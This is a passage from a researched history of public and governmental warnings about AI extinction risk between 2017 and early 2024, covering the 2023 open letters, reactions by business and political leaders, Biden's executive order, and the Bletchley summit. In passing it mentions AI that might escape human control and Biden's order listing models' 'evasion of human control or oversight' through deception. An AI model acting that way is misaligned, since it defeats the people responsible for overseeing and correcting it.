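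The UN talks on those weapons began in November 2017. Two years later the member states endorsed eleven guiding principles, including human responsibility for any decision to use such a weapon. The principles were not binding, and there was still no treaty at the end of 2022. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that set stricter rules for riskier uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but contained nothing about superintelligence.

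After the Shanghai debate, prominent people warned of extinction less often. ControlAI's collection of quotations has nothing from Musk between March 2018 and February 2023. The group chose its examples and left out what he said to Ma, but the gap is consistent with the overall decline in warnings. The clearest official acknowledgement of the danger came during this period, in September 2021, when Johnson's government said in its National AI Strategy that it took seriously the long-term risk of general AI whose goals do not match ours. It promised to monitor the risk but proposed no law to deal with it.

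## Spring 2023: two open letters make extinction a mainstream subject

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions in fluent prose. Most people had previously had to rely on what figures like Hawking or Musk said AI might become, but now anyone with a web browser could ask a machine for a poem, a contract or a computer program and judge the result. By the following spring, millions of people were using chatbots for work, entertainment and companionship, as Roose noted in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023).

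Business leaders took notice too. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. By early May 2023, companies had mentioned AI over 1,070 times on their first-quarter earnings calls, more than twice as often as a year earlier, according to Mollman's *Warren Buffett likens unleashing of A.I. to that of atomic bomb* (2023).

ChatGPT was weak evidence that machines might kill everyone, since it largely reproduced patterns in the text it had learned from. But it shook the belief that general AI was decades away, a belief that had let Obama's officials put off dealing with the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies such systems, left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely. He told CNN he had "suddenly realized that these things are getting smarter than us".

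### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Musk had funded in 2015. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a more capable model than the one behind the first ChatGPT, eight days before the letter's date.

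"Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked whether people should let machines fill their "information channels with propaganda and untruth", automate every job, "including the fulfilling ones", develop nonhuman minds that might one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and "risk loss of control of our civilization". The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. People who cared only about propaganda or jobs could sign it alongside people who feared superintelligence.

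The signatories were much more specific about their demands than their fears. They wanted a pause that included every major developer and that outsiders could verify, with a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Musk's vague request for "oversight" in 2017 had included almost none of these measures.

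The meaning of "more powerful than GPT-4" was unclear. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) argued that the amount of computation in a training run is a good guide to a model's power, so the pause could apply to runs above a set amount. The organisers conceded that better governance would take longer than six months, but hoped a pause would build the political will for it. They also thought the laboratories would privately welcome a pause but were afraid of losing ground to competitors, much as Musk had argued in 2017.

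The organisers cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists stopped some experiments on recombinant DNA and agreed on safety rules at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California. That pause worked, but few of the biologists had investors who expected a product.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) reported it on 29 March, and 27,565 had by 5 May. The best-known non-specialists were Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Yuval Noah Harari and Andrew Yang, who had warned about automation in his 2020 presidential campaign. The co-founder of Pinterest, the chief executive of Getty Images and the director of the social media documentary *The Social Dilemma* also signed. Harari and Yang had both worried that machines would make people superfluous, so the letter's question about jobs was at least as close to their earlier concerns as its question about losing control.

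The list of signatories does not reliably show what the people on it believed. The institute's staff wrote the letter with advice from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, and everyone else first saw it when the institute invited them to sign. Some signatories later qualified their support, and other people listed said they had never signed. The institute admitted that pranksters had added false names after the letter leaked on social media.

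The heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, signed the letter, but no executive of a leading laboratory did. Sam Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune (2023). No leading laboratory announced a pause.

### Twenty-two words and no remedy

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", and they put it in the same class as pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies.

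David Krueger, an AI researcher at Cambridge, first proposed the statement, according to a CNN report on WRAL TechWire. The organisers showed it to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton, and it then reached the AI laboratories, where employees began to sign. The chief executives of three leading AI companies also signed: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

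The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that he had left out remedies on purpose. He wanted to unite people who agreed that advanced AI was dangerous but disagreed about which danger was worst and what to do about it. He said a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message.

He also wanted to create what the center called "common knowledge". Many people in the industry were worried but thought they were almost alone, and a public list would show them how many others felt the same. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for executives who had voiced such concerns only in private. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had played down the danger in 2015, also signed.

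The statement gives no probability, date or explanation of how AI would kill people. Its force comes from comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, two dangers that governments already spend money on and nobody dismisses as science fiction. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks argued that it was not too early to prepare for AI, because few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19. He also argued that countries could work together on AI as they had to reduce the danger of nuclear war.

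The signatories were ranking a priority, not estimating a risk. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a hundred could sign as readily as someone who thinks it is one in two, because either chance would justify a serious effort. In its headline, the center went further than the statement and announced a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Bruce Schneier, a security expert who had signed, soon explained on his blog that he had been thinking about the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not the word "extinction".

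The comparison also has a weakness, because nobody has evidence about superintelligence like the centuries of records doctors have on epidemics or what physicists know about nuclear weapons. Readers who agreed that epidemics and nuclear weapons deserved priority had little reason to add superintelligence, other than who had signed the statement.

The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* included people from well outside AI. People could sign either as AI scientists or as notable figures, and TheWrap's *AI Leaders Warn* pointed out that the musician Grimes and Sam Harris signed as notable figures. Gates and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, appear near the top. Further down, the list includes a former president of Estonia, a former prime minister of Nepal, an Apollo 9 astronaut, the actor Ramy Youssef, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and two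 members of the House of Lords.

A few of these people were experts on the dangers AI was being compared to. Andy Weber had run the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, and Allison Macfarlane had chaired the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Their experience qualified them to speak about how governments handle catastrophic risks, but not about how likely AI was to become one.

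The center checked each signature by email or personal contact to avoid the false signatures that had appeared on the pause letter. It released the statement during a meeting of American and European officials in Sweden, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. Heads of government took up the warning within weeks.

### Buffett and Cameron compare AI with weapons

The investor Warren Buffett had also compared AI to nuclear weapons, at Berkshire Hathaway's annual meeting on 6 May. Gates had shown him ChatGPT about three months earlier. Buffett found it "amazing" but said it made him "a little bit worried", because "we won't be able to un-invent it".

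Buffett said America had built the atom bomb for a very good reason, but asked whether unleashing that power was good "for the next 200 years of the world". He then adapted a remark of Einstein's and said that AI "can change everything in the world except how men think and behave". He seemed to fear that people would misuse a power they could never give up, which could happen even if AI stayed under human control. Hendrycks found a reason to hope for cooperation in the history of the bomb, but Buffett took it to show that an invention can't be undone.

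Buffett mentioned extinction only as a joke. He told an Omaha television station that he had asked Gates to bring ChatGPT back when Buffett could ask it how it would "get rid of the human race", so that he could see the answer and "pull the plug out before it does it". Like Obama's joke about the power cord, this assumes that someone could still switch the machine off. Buffett did not call for any policy. His 99-year-old business partner, Charlie Munger, was sceptical of the excitement about AI and drew applause when he said, "I think old-fashioned intelligence works pretty well."

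In July 2023 a Canadian television interviewer asked the film director James Cameron whether he shared the fears of leading AI researchers, putting the question in terms of human extinction, according to Mediaite's *James Cameron Believes AI Can Spark a ‘Nuclear Arms Race’*. Cameron replied that he absolutely did. "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen," he said, referring to *The Terminator*, his film about a killer robot from a future in which machines are wiping out humanity.

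More seriously, Cameron called the weaponisation of AI "the biggest danger" and expected an arms race in which each side builds such weapons because it believes the other will. In CTV News' *'I warned you guys in 1984,' 'Terminator' filmmaker James Cameron says*, he imagined computers fighting a battle too fast for people to intervene and de-escalate. His warning is closer to Musk's about a third world war than to the 22-word statement. In the same interview, Cameron doubted that AI could write a film script that would move an audience, so his fear of AI weapons did not depend on believing that AI would surpass people at everything.

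### Gates signs the warning and calls the risks manageable

Gates's position was less clear than Buffett's or Cameron's. In his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI has begun*, he listed books by Bostrom and Max Tegmark among those that had shaped his thinking, which strengthens the case that *Superintelligence* influenced him. But he wrote in the same essay that AI's recent progress had not made the problem of controlling it more urgent. In April he told Reuters that a pause would not solve the challenges, and in May he signed the extinction statement.

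On 11 July Gates published *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, an essay whose title seemed to contradict what he had signed. He discussed faked videos and misinformation, cyberattacks, lost jobs, biased or invented answers, and students who let AI do their writing. For each risk he offered a remedy or a precedent. For example, teachers had adapted to calculators, and AI could help detect the fakes it produces.

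Gates said he was not dealing with a future AI able to learn any subject. He asked what would happen if such a system set goals that conflicted with humanity's, and whether anyone should build it, but did not answer. He was therefore calling only the nearer risks "manageable", which is consistent with his signature. TIME made the same point and added that Gates still owned a stake in Microsoft, one of the biggest investors in OpenAI.

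He mainly argued that people have managed new dangers before. After the first car crashes, they introduced speed limits, safety standards and licences rather than banning cars. That precedent is relevant to harms people can learn from, such as faked videos and phishing emails. But it is little reassurance about a disaster that ends civilisation, as Musk had argued to the governors.

Gates opposed the pause, arguing that cybercriminals and would-be bioterrorists would keep working and that the people who defend against them should too. But the Future of Life Institute had asked only the few developers able to train models beyond GPT-4 to pause, and people could have kept using existing products. Gates could still object that defenders would have to wait longer for better tools. He suggested a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, to address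 the danger of a race in cyberweapons. Altman and two colleagues had proposed a similar agency that May.

Gates has since become more worried about some of these nearer dangers. In January 2026 he said that bioterrorists using open-source AI tools to design a weapon were a greater risk than a natural pandemic, Fortune (2026) reported. Later that year he suggested reserving some jobs for humans, according to GeekWire.

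### What 119 chief executives told Yale

At an online meeting on 12 June 2023, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, asked 119 chief executives whether AI could destroy humanity and how soon. They included the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom. Eight per cent said it could do so in five years and 34% said ten, while 58% said it could never happen and they were "not worried".

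Most headlines added the first two groups together, as in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, a CNN report republished by East Idaho News. Chief executives in the 42% only had to think this could happen, not that it was likely. The three answers also add up to 100%, so a chief executive who thought AI might destroy humanity in thirty years had no answer that fit. The respondents had all accepted an invitation to discuss AI, so their answers cannot represent chief executives in general.

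CNN reported that on a separate question, 42% said the potential catastrophe was overstated and 58% said it was not. If everyone answered both questions, at least 16% of the group believed both that AI could never destroy humanity and that talk of catastrophe was not exaggerated, perhaps because they had a smaller catastrophe in mind. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* reported the opposite split, with 42% expecting that AI could have catastrophic implications and 58% disagreeing, so this second result is less certain than the first.

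The executives agreed much more about AI's opportunities. Only 13% thought people were overstating them, and in the discussion one executive after another described how they already used AI. Walmart's Doug McMillon said it often felt as if "we're only limited by our imaginations". At least some of those who believed AI could destroy humanity within ten years were evidently still buying it.

Sonnenfeld told CNN that the results were "pretty dark and alarming". Two weeks later, Sonnenfeld, Romer and colleagues complained in *True believers, profiteers, and curious creators* (2023) that the press had "seized upon these alarmist concerns" and ignored the range of views at the event.

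### Were the companies advertising?

Critics soon asked why companies would announce that their own product might kill everyone. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, had suggested in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power was good marketing for an executive like Altman, because a machine that could end the world would have the power that customers and investors are paying for.

The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated Merchant's argument on the day of the extinction statement. It also cited Alex Kantrowitz, a technology writer, who noted that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque and speculated that its campaign might be connected to AI executives' calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and then gained a say in writing it. The center did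 not immediately answer the newspaper's question about its funding.

Altman had told the Senate that month that governments should regulate AI, and he favoured licences for the makers of the largest models. Licences can protect the public, but they can also keep out small competitors who cannot afford to comply. Sonnenfeld and his co-authors pointed out that American regulators of railways, communications and aviation had often favoured the large companies they were supposed to control. An executive could sincerely fear extinction and still prefer rules that suited his company, so the suspicion of self-interested regulation does not depend on the one about marketing.

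Hendrycks in effect answered both with his account of the "coming-out", which implied that executives had worried in private, where it brought them no publicity. The Future of Life Institute, which had been accused of hype in March, said that AI already competed with people at many tasks. It acknowledged that it might be wrong to expect human-level AI soon, but said the consequences would be profound if it was right. That argument is a reason to take the subject seriously, but it doesn't settle what the companies' motives were.

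A marketing motive explains the executives' signatures better than those of the other signatories. Hinton had given up his job at Google, and a former president of Estonia had no AI product to sell. Meta would also have gained from making AI look powerful, yet its leaders did not sign. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called the idea that AI poses a grave threat "preposterously ridiculous" two weeks later, according to Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023).

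The critics' best evidence is that the heads of the leading laboratories signed the one-sentence statement, which required nothing of them, but not the letter that would have stopped their most important work. Fear of losing to competitors does not fully explain this, because the letter asked all of them to stop at once. Altman may have been sincere in objecting that the letter lacked technical detail, but he then signed the statement, which had none.

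Musk attracted the opposite suspicion, because a pause by the leading companies might have helped him. After he signed the letter, reports appeared that he was backing a ChatGPT rival called TruthGPT, and on 12 July he announced a new AI company (WRAL TechWire, 2023). The Future of Life Institute had argued that a six-month pause was too short for anyone to catch up.

### Did extinction crowd out present harms?

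Other critics objected to the subject itself. The pause letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their co-authors on that paper publicly rejected the letter within days, arguing that it dwelt on hypothetical future minds and neglected people whom AI companies were already harming.

TIME pointed out that an OpenAI contractor had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour, and that the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors were suing OpenAI and Meta for training AI on their books without permission. Gates had discussed neither problem in his essay, though he too wrote that thinking about long-term risks "should not come at the expense of the more immediate ones". Sonnenfeld and his co-authors placed the economist Lawrence Summers and the biographer Walter Isaacson among those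 who wanted international rules, and wrote that some in this camp considered talk of extinction "an unwelcome distraction" from social harms such as lost jobs.

The Future of Life Institute replied that it found present harms "deeply concerning" and had supported rules against several of them, including the European Union's AI Act. Its letter had also begun with concerns about propaganda and jobs. That may be why Daron Acemoglu, an economist known for his worries about wages and inequality, signed it. Sonnenfeld and his co-authors placed him in the same camp as Summers and Isaacson.

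The reply was harder to make for the 22-word statement, which mentions no present harm. Hendrycks wrote on Twitter that societies can manage several risks at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'". He thought it would be reckless to address only present harms and equally reckless to ignore them. He was right that nobody has to choose between the two in principle, but the critics were talking about newspaper space and politicians' time, which are limited. Only evidence about what people read and worry about could settle whether attention to one risk reduces attention to the other, and researchers later gathered such evidence in experiments.

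In June 2023 the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Sonnenfeld and his co-authors wrote that coverage of the 42% "far overshadowed" their own account of what came out of the summit. But that account was a guide to how chief executives were using AI in their businesses, not a report on bias or low pay.

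## June to November 2023: heads of government take up the warning

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, discussed existential threats before the 22-word statement appeared. On 24 May 2023 he met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. Their joint account of the meeting, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Sunak had never publicly acknowledged such a threat before, according to Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges 'Existential' Risk Of AI*, and his government had generally been positive about AI.

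Six days later the Center for AI Safety published its statement, which all three executives signed. Sunak told broadcasters that day that people would be concerned by reports of "an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear wars". STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reports that he wanted them to be reassured.

On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety. In the press release, the government noted that dozens of experts had warned a week earlier that AI might "endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons". No other document from these months links a government's decision so closely to the statement. The press release shows that officials thought the warning was a good reason to give the public, but it doesn't prove that the statement caused the summit, since Sunak had already discussed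 international cooperation with the three executives in May.

Sunak was careful not to endorse the warning. On the day of the announcement, he said he wanted to avoid "scaremongering", according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023). At London Tech Week that month, with Hassabis beside him, someone asked whether he believed there was an existential risk. The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* reported that he talked about jobs and misuse before mentioning dangers "that some would call existential".

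### Guterres and von der Leyen quote the experts

António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, overstated the warning at a press briefing on 12 June. He told reporters that scientists and experts had called AI an "existential threat to humanity" and put it "on a par" with nuclear war. The signatories had asked governments to give the two dangers similar priority, but had not called them equally grave.

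Guterres's briefing was about lies and hatred on social media. In *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he said that people must take the experts seriously but that AI must not distract them from "the damage digital technology is already doing". An Al Jazeera reporter then asked for his assessment. He said the opportunities were immense, but for him "the central question" was whether AI would remove human agency, and he feared "a monster that nobody will be able to control". He had long asked governments to prohibit weapons that kill without human agency, so his concern about agency covered both the present danger and the distant one.

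Guterres liked the idea of an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Altman and two colleagues had proposed in May. He thought the atomic agency's advantage was its combination of deep expertise and some regulatory powers, but only member states could create such a body. He had recently heard from Altman at a meeting of senior UN managers. He was struck that AI's developers were the first to call for regulation, though he said "it's not clear what exactly some of them mean".

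On 18 July Britain convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, again attributed the warning of "catastrophic and existential risks" to the technology's creators. But he also took the UN Charter's words about protecting succeeding generations as a mandate to deal with long-term global risks, and said himself that "AI poses just such a risk."

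He also told the Council that AI would be harder to govern than nuclear material because people could move software around the world with very little trace, powerful models were already in public hands, and private companies led the field. These are serious problems for an agency modelled on the nuclear one, because nuclear inspectors need to be able to find and measure the material they monitor. His firmest demand was that states finish negotiating, by 2026, a binding ban on autonomous weapons that work without human control.

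Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the full 22-word warning to the European Parliament on 13 September in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023). Most of the plan she then set out predated the warning. She asked members to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. Her newer idea was a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. She also offered start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers to train their models.

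Von der Leyen attributed the sentence to "leading AI developers, academics and experts", and the other leaders also cited experts or AI's creators. None of them mentioned Grimes, Ramy Youssef or the former heads of government who had signed as notable figures, though the celebrity signatures may have helped the statement get into the newspapers.

### Sunak on losing control and not losing sleep

Sunak gave his fullest account of the danger on 26 October at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, a week before his summit. His government had just published its analysis of AI's risks, including an assessment by the intelligence services. *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) began with nearer dangers, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse. Sunak then said "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity "could lose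 control of AI completely", through a kind of AI sometimes called superintelligence.

He then quoted the 22-word statement as though it made the same point. Losing control of AI does not necessarily mean extinction, but his listeners could easily have thought the two dangers were the same.

He then played down his warning, saying this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He still argued for acting, because the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if the unlikely did happen, and because many of the biggest developers were themselves worried.

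Sunak did not propose new laws, however. He said companies should not be "marking their own homework", but governments could not write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". He would first build expertise inside government through an AI Safety Institute, which would examine and test new models. In 2017 Musk had similarly asked for insight first and rules afterwards. But Musk had also warned that waiting to understand a danger might mean acting too late, and Sunak's only answer to that was a promise to learn quickly.

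The promise did not impress the philosopher Carissa Véliz. In comments published by the University of Oxford, she called Britain "notoriously averse to regulating AI" and found it interesting that Sunak thought the country especially suited to lead on safety.

### A Mission: Impossible film and Biden's executive order

On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, a set of instructions to federal agencies that needed no vote in Congress. The Associated Press reported the same day that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*). The film's villain, a rogue AI called "the Entity", sinks a submarine and kills the crew in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with Biden and said that "if he hadn't already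 been concerned" before the film, the president "saw plenty more to worry about".

Biden had been worried about AI for months when the film opened in American cinemas in July, consistent with the first half of Reed's remark. In May he told the heads of AI companies that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", Fox News reported. On 1 June, in his *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy*, Biden (2023) told graduating cadets that he had met eight leading AI scientists and that some were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning". He called climate change an "existential threat" in that speech but did not use the phrase about AI.

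Biden had also seen demonstrations of AI. Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, wrote that Prabhakar, his science adviser, took a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 and "showed the future" to him. Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, described an April lesson in which Biden saw ChatGPT demonstrated, along with AI-made pictures of himself and his dog Commander and faked videos of himself. Reed recalled that Biden also heard about software that can imitate a voice from three seconds of recording.

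Boak and O'Brien reported that the fakes led Biden to prioritize labels and watermarks for AI-generated material, and his order required the Commerce Department to write guidance on both. Nobody has identified any part of the order that came from the film.

Other influences were at least as strong. Biden thought the government had dealt with social media too late and did not want to repeat the mistake. Labour and civil rights groups pressed the White House about harms such as mistaken arrests after faulty facial recognition. Barack Obama discussed AI with Biden over lunch in June, met company heads and members of Congress, and helped draft the policy. In 2016 Obama had been more concerned with hackers and misuse than with machines taking over, and the order had a similar emphasis. Levy wrote that it all happened "because ChatGPT had stunned the world". Klare (2023), in *Biden Issues Executive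 Order on AI Safety*, called the order a response to growing public anxiety, which the extinction warnings had no doubt increased. The film was a minor influence at most, though it may have made one kind of danger more vivid to Biden.

Biden's order did not mention extinction, but it briefly addressed the fear of losing control of AI. The dangers in its definition of a dangerous model included help with making biological weapons, powerful cyberattacks and "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Using the Defense Production Act, a law written for the Korean War, Biden required leading developers to share safety test results with the government for future models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a very large amount of computing.

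### Harris asks what "existential" means

Vice President Kamala Harris flew to London for Sunak's summit and spoke at the American embassy on 1 November, while the summit's first day was under way elsewhere. She began with cyberattacks on a new scale and biological weapons that "could endanger the lives of millions". She said these were often called existential threats because they could endanger humanity's existence. Both examples involve people misusing AI, and she left out AI that escapes human control.

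Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, then turned to people AI was already hurting. When a faulty algorithm removes an old man from his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit faked photographs, a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy whose citizens can't tell fact from fiction.

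Harris wanted governments to define AI safety as covering "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions. If safety meant only preventing the end of humanity, a company could call its system safe even if the system took away a patient's treatment, and the new safety institutes could ignore the patient. She had a strong case for including the victims she described, because their injuries were certain and they had a claim on the government whether or not superintelligence ever arrived.

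Someone who fears extinction can accept every one of her examples and still object to calling them "existential". A court can free the wrongly imprisoned father, and an insurer can restore the old man's cover. These remedies often come late or not at all, but people are still there to provide them. Nobody would be left to correct a mistake that killed everyone, and all later generations would be lost too. The term "existential risk" was coined to mark that difference, and using the word for a cancelled health plan obscures it. The two kinds of harm also need different remedies, since an audit for racial bias will not reveal whether a model can deceive the people who test it.

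This reply answers people who think the dangers are equally large, which Harris had not claimed. She called the threats to humanity "without question" profound and said that the other harms "feel existential" to many people. The weakness in her position was that she gave no order of priority. An institute with limited staff has to decide whether to test a model for bias or for its ability to design a virus, and "the full spectrum" does not help it choose.

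The month before Harris's speech, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president, had reached a similar view. It wrote in *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023) that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI". The committee added that such arguments should not crowd out AI's opportunities either, a concern Harris did not express in those terms. The Spectator Australia's *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (2023) called her speech "14 minutes of waffle".

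### Twenty-eight countries at Bletchley Park

Sunak held the summit on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and others broke German codes during the Second World War. Harris, von der Leyen and Guterres came, but most leaders of the large democracies sent ministers. Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only other head of government from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, to attend. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology. Sunak had defended inviting China, saying that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

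Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and other companies also attended, Alice Chambers reported in Technology Record. So did Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The people who had issued the spring's warnings were now at the same event as governments that could act on them.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They acknowledged "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the most capable models. They said this harm could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse.

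The words "extinction", "existential" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the declaration. A catastrophe can kill many thousands of people and still leave humanity able to recover, so a government could sign the declaration without accepting the 22-word statement. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the countries had agreed AI poses "a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity", but the governments had written only about catastrophic harm and had not said it would affect humanity as a whole.

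The governments also left out military uses of AI, which Guterres had put at the centre of his demands in July. They agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and promised to cooperate on research, testing and further summits. The declaration contains no pause, licences or binding rules. Near the beginning, the governments affirmed that bias, privacy and fairness needed urgent attention, so Harris could support the text as easily as Sunak.

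People who feared extinction were fairly pleased with the Bletchley Declaration. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worry about extinction, graded its wording "maybe B+" in the discussion *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*. The writer noted that it did not mention an AI takeover or human extinction, but thought the number and importance of the countries involved was very good. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, welcomed the "particularly strong responsibility" it placed on developers. Others wanted more detail, according to ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*.

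Although vague, the phrase about "issues of control" marked a real change. In 2016, Obama's officials thought long-term fears about AI should have little impact on policy. Seven years later, the United States and China both endorsed a text that treated controlling AI as a problem for governments.

### King Charles's message and Musk's evening with Sunak

King Charles III, who was on a state visit to Kenya, addressed the summit in a recorded message. He ranked the rise of powerful AI with the discovery of electricity, the splitting of the atom, the World Wide Web and even the harnessing of fire. He noted predictions that AI could surpass human abilities and even human understanding, and he called for the urgency and unity that countries had sought in dealing with climate change. He also spoke of protecting people's privacy and livelihoods, and of AI's promise in treating cancer and other diseases.

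The king did not mention extinction. By convention, a British monarch stays out of political disputes and speaks on official occasions with the government's agreement, so his message is better evidence of the view Sunak's government wanted to present than of any fear he held privately. In 2026, Charles held his own meetings about AI.

On the evening of 2 November, Sunak interviewed Musk in front of business leaders at Lancaster House in London. Musk said AI would probably do good, but the chance of it going wrong was not zero. He wanted governments to act as a referee. He worried that a humanoid robot could follow a person anywhere, and said it would need a reliable off switch. He also predicted a time when nobody would need a job. This made Sunak uneasy, because he believed work gives people meaning.

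Musk also had a commercial interest in AI, and his company xAI announced its first chatbot, Grok, within days. Sunak had given him a friendly platform a week after saying that AI companies should not mark their own homework, although Musk used it to ask for outside supervision.

### What followed, and what the documents say about why

Sunak justified his AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind, in the same speech in which he quoted the 22-word statement. The institute grew out of a government taskforce whose first £100 million already appears in the account of the 24 May meeting, six days before the statement. The taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had published an essay in April urging companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". The warnings' influence is therefore clearer in the institute's purpose and leadership than in its funding. The institute could test models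 that companies chose to share, but it had no power to stop their release.

Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute in her London speech. She said it would write rigorous standards for testing models meant for public use, and her announcement did not link it to extinction. American agencies carried out Biden's order on schedule. They had completed more than one hundred actions within a year, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), but the order ranged from privacy to workers' rights, so the count is a poor measure of how they dealt with the most extreme risks.

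The origins of the scientific panel are easier to trace. Von der Leyen asked for one immediately after reading out the statement, and Sunak proposed one in October. At the summit, Sunak announced that Bengio, who had signed both open letters that spring, would lead the first report. It became the *International AI Safety Report*.

Members of the European Parliament had begun to write rules for general-purpose models before the 22-word statement appeared, so it cannot have started that work. But legislators did copy a phrase from the 28 countries' Bletchley declaration into the AI Act, which became law in 2024. In explaining why the most capable models need extra rules, they listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

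## 2024 to early 2025: a California bill fails and governments turn to competition

After the Bletchley summit, prominent people kept warning governments about AI, usually as one of several dangers. On 15 February 2024 The Elders, a group of former presidents, prime ministers and diplomats that Nelson Mandela founded, published an open letter with the Future of Life Institute. The Elders (2024) wrote, "We are at a precipice," and asked world leaders for "long-view leadership" on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. More than 130 people signed at the start, according to Duncan (2024), in *Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity*. They included the former prime ministers Gordon Brown and Julia Gillard, the businessman Richard Branson and the singers Annie Lennox and Peter Gabriel.

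The Elders called all four dangers "existential threats", but they were less sure about AI than about the other three, writing that "we do not yet know how significant the emerging risks" will be. They wanted a pandemic treaty and new arms control talks, but on AI they asked governments only to "start to build the global governance" that would stop it becoming "a runaway risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* has 2,672 signatures, far fewer than the 31,810 on the 2023 pause letter.

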